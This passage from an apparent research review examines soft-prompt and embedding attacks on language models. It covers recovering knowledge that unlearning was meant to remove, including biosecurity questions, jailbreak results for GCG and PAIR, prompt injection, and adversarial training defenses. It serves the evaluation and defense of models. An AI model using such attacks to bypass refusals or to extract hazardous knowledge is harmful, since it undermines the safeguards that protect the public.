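The bound holds only if the search finds the best vectors, which gradient descent can fail to do. Che and colleagues found that, across many models, the success of embedding attacks correlated with the success of text attacks. But only the attacks that fine-tuned the model's weights reliably outperformed the best text attack. A failed search over vectors is therefore better evidence of safety than a failed search over text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

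### Counting the vectors a behavior needs

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the length of a soft prompt to measure how far a model is from a behavior. For a model $M$, task data $D$ and a loss threshold $T$, the distance is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\},$$

where $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss with $n$ trained vectors. A behavior that needs one vector is close at hand, and one that needs hundreds is remote. The tasks had no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looked for the point at which more vectors stopped helping. The table gives losses on new data for two small Pythia models.

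| Task and model | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token (410M) | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens (410M) | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Find a path on a small grid (410M) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves (160M) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text (410M) | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

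The last row is a useful check because Pythia had already been trained to predict this text, and adding the vectors did not improve its predictions. The vectors easily make the model repeat a token, while performance on chess kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91.

Even with the best chess prompts, the model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby concludes that the model may have no real chess ability, only miscellaneous abilities that a long prompt can use, for example to get the notation right. The prompt may also have taught the model something. In the chess task, a separate small network with about 99,000 trained values computed each vector from the players' ratings. A prompt of 1,024 vectors therefore had about 100 million trained values, while the model being tested had 160 million parameters. With so many trained values in the prompt, a falling loss is weak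 evidence that the model already had the ability.

The counts also depend on how well training went. On the grid task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, although the optimizer could in principle have made the extra ones harmless. Nordby had to stop most runs early for lack of computing power, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

Nordby also tested how deep chat training goes by training soft prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama predict web text as the original model does. Without soft prompts, the chat version's loss was 0.0245 higher than the original's. With 64 vectors on each model, the gap fell to 0.0087, a reduction of about two thirds without any change to the weights. The comparison needs a prompt on both models because the vectors also adapt a model to the new dataset, which lowers its loss without undoing chat training. The prompted chat model was still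 much more likely to write dialogues.

### Knowledge a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. If some input can still make the model produce that knowledge, the training hid it rather than removed it.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 simple questions about the books.

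| Test | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model with optimized vectors, many attempts | up to 30.9% |
| The same, on questions not used in the optimization | 28.6% |
| Vectors and random sampling together | 38.2% |

The experiment suggests that the knowledge came from the model. The optimizer's target text did not contain the answers, and the vectors worked almost as well on new questions. Using 20 vectors instead of one lowered the best score to 25.5%, whereas we would expect more vectors to raise it if they were storing answers.

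The scores are not directly comparable, because the tests with many attempts counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of the responses. Sampling 100 responses without vectors did nearly as well as the attack, so much of the increase from 3.6% may come from the number of attempts. A model that had never read the books would also get some questions right this way, but the main results don't include such a model for comparison.

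Che and colleagues ran a broader test on Llama 3 8B using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives 25%. They applied eight unlearning methods and picked the best version from each. These models scored 24–32%, and the best text attack on each raised the scores to only 27–39%. Attacks that altered weights or activations brought seven of the eight back to 57–71%. The eighth had lost much of its ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning in 16 steps or fewer.

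A more recent survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), also reports that existing unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) likewise found that good results on ordinary questions do not guarantee that a model will resist deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

### How much a vector can carry

Vectors can also make a model state something it never learned, because they have room to carry the statement themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the capacity of twenty vectors and of twenty tokens is

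$$20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \approx 1{,}310{,}000 \text{ bits}, \qquad 20 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 340 \text{ bits}.$$

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text a model can reproduce from a single vector, training a separate vector for each passage. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568-token passages from books with at least 99% of the tokens correct. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, so it was not reciting from memory. The limit was 792 tokens for random words, which the model can't predict from its knowledge of English.

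By their estimate, one vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7% of its theoretical capacity, while the answer to a four-way multiple-choice question takes two bits. In two smaller models, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. If that also holds for the larger model, twenty vectors could supply nearly 100,000 bits, almost 300 times the limit for twenty tokens.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the same thing as a matter of control. The targets were random tokens, and the search could alter the vectors at the first $a$ positions. The longest target it could force half the time was

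$$t_{\max} = \kappa a,$$

with $\kappa$ about 24 for the smallest Pythia model and well over 100 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Dividing the bits in a vector by the bits it controls gives the model's "attack resistance",

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 |V|},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $p$ the bits per number and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For the smallest model this is $512 \times 16 / (24.2 \times 15.6) \approx 22$. All five Pythia models fell between 15 and 25.

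When Fort replaced real tokens instead, he needed about eight of them to force a single output token in the smallest model. One free vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control as one token. Per bit of input, however, tokens were 2.6 times as efficient. Vectors are so powerful because they hold many more bits, and attacks with them can succeed without any special weakness in the model.

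### Separating what the model knew from what the vectors supplied

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that this can badly mislead an audit. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model released before the dataset can't have been trained on the answers. For each question, they optimized vectors towards the correct answer and counted how many vectors it took to produce that answer.

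| Version of Llama 2 | Average number of vectors needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for Llama 3 were similar. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer. Chen and colleagues also forced the models to produce random characters. One vector could force a string of 150, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten could force over 400.

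If an auditor optimizes an input to produce a specific answer, the attack will produce that answer whether or not the model already contained it. Chen and colleagues go further and reject soft-prompt attacks as a way of auditing unlearning. Their experiments don't justify rejecting attacks like Schwinn and colleagues', which optimized toward a target that didn't include the answer. Both kinds of attack can show that some input makes the model produce the answer, but showing that the model already contained it requires controls.

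| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test on questions not used in the optimization | Vectors that store particular answers | Vectors that carry a general hint |
| Use very few vectors | Vectors that store a long answer key | One vector can still hold a long passage |
| Attack a model that never learned the material | Success that requires no knowledge | Differences between the two models |
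| Aim at random text | A mistaken belief that vectors can't force long answers | Where a real answer came from |

New questions are a weaker control than they seem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on the remaining questions, which those facts should not have helped it answer. The questions must contain clues to their answers, such as a pattern in how the correct options are written, and a soft prompt could learn those clues too.

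For this reason, the most informative control is a model that never learned the material. If the same attack scores 50% on the unlearned model and 45% on the control, at most five percentage points are evidence of surviving knowledge. TOFU makes this control easy to obtain because it uses fictional authors. For Harry Potter or biology, it would require training a comparable model without the relevant texts, which is expensive.

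### When the attacker has only text

An optimized prompt limited to real tokens can store much less information than a soft prompt, but it can still store some answers. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier test in which a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that storing enough correct answers to reach that score takes about 1,430 bits.

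The string had room for the answers, but that doesn't show it contained them. The search used fewer than ten of the benchmark's nearly 1,300 questions, so there was little opportunity for the other answers to enter the string. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to show that information can enter a string from the model it is optimized on. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers until it overfitted, optimized a string on that model with seven questions, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

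They interpret this as knowledge injected through the prompt. But the string may have just made the original model better at multiple-choice tests. Optimizing a string on the original model in the same way would have distinguished between the two explanations. The second is plausible because, in another of their results, an unlearned model given an optimized string scored 53.9% when the score depended on which letter the model found most probable, but only 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. They recommend testing several answer formats and reporting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add.

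The same problem affects a test in *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method. The test optimizes 20 tokens towards the correct answer. At Fort's rate of eight optimized tokens per forced output token, 20 tokens could force only two or three arbitrary ones. That is too few for a full sentence, but enough for a short name or an opening that makes the rest easy to predict.

*REBEL* (2026) uses a second language model to write and refine the prompts, and argues that a model that has truly forgotten something should not reliably reveal it to any attacker who can only write prompts. This is true as long as the prompts don't give the answer away. A person can check this by reading the prompts, which isn't possible with vectors.

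How much any of this matters depends on what an attacker can reach:

- **Anyone with the weights** can feed in whatever vectors they like, so for a downloadable model an embedding attack is a real threat. They can also fine-tune the model, which Che and colleagues found more effective. Forcing an answer is no threat in itself, because the attacker has to know the answer first. The danger lies in vectors that bring out knowledge the attacker lacks.
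- **Users of a text interface** can't enter vectors. A soft prompt that works doesn't show that they could get the same result, though a thorough search that fails is reassuring. Nordby recommends the method to developers and approved outside testers for this reason, since it gives ordinary users nothing to copy.
- **Some systems fall in between.** Fort notes that models may receive images or retrieved documents as vectors. Someone who controls those sources has more influence than a person typing, although an image can produce only the vectors that the image encoder is able to output.

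### Training against vectors protects against text

Even where nobody can enter a vector, vectors and text may exploit the same weakness. The best evidence comes from a defense. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests while an optimizer shifted the embeddings of the request to make compliance more likely. In simplified form, with $y$ as a refusal and $\hat{y}$ as a harmful answer, the training solves

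$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the shift that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable, with each token's shift limited to 5 to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The full method adds terms that keep the model useful.

This training included no token attacks, yet it made the models much better at resisting them. The tests used 40 harmful requests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One version of Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests. These attacks included GCG's strings and PAIR, in which a language model writes readable prompts, so the training helped against readable text as well as gibberish. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against one model, compared with 40% against a version trained on token attacks. Training on token attacks also took about 299 times as much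 computation. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models.

The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning on one model without the shifts, and it gained no robustness, so the shifts must be what helped. Across variants of the same model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG (0.99), but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was calculated from only about four variants.

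This result is evidence that embedding attacks can be relevant to text, but it doesn't extend to every soft prompt, because a weakness found close to real text is more likely to affect real text than one found far from it. Each shifted vector stayed close to the token it started from, and the request kept its words, while the four conciseness vectors are far from any token.

The defense also has drawbacks. Stronger shifts made the models more robust but less capable. The models also learned the style of the training requests, which were mostly blunt commands, and sometimes complied when the same request was phrased as a polite question.

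Several groups have built on the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 version that adds some token attacks and takes about as long to run as the original. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) lists MixAT as an improvement in robustness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation of why training on shifted embeddings helps defend against text attacks. For a linear transformer, which is a simplified network, it proves an upper bound on the damage that text attacks can do, and the bound falls as the shifts used in training grow. The proof suggested a change to the training, which the researchers tested on six real models against six attacks.

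The benefit does not always appear. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model processes. The researchers tried six ways of training Llama 3.1 8B against optimized vectors, and none did better than training on a fixed set of written attacks. They went back to searching for text, which is also what real attackers supply. Their vectors filled ten extra positions inside or after the injected text, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues slightly changed the embeddings of existing tokens. That may explain the different results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Training the same model with each kind of vector, on the same attacks, would test this.
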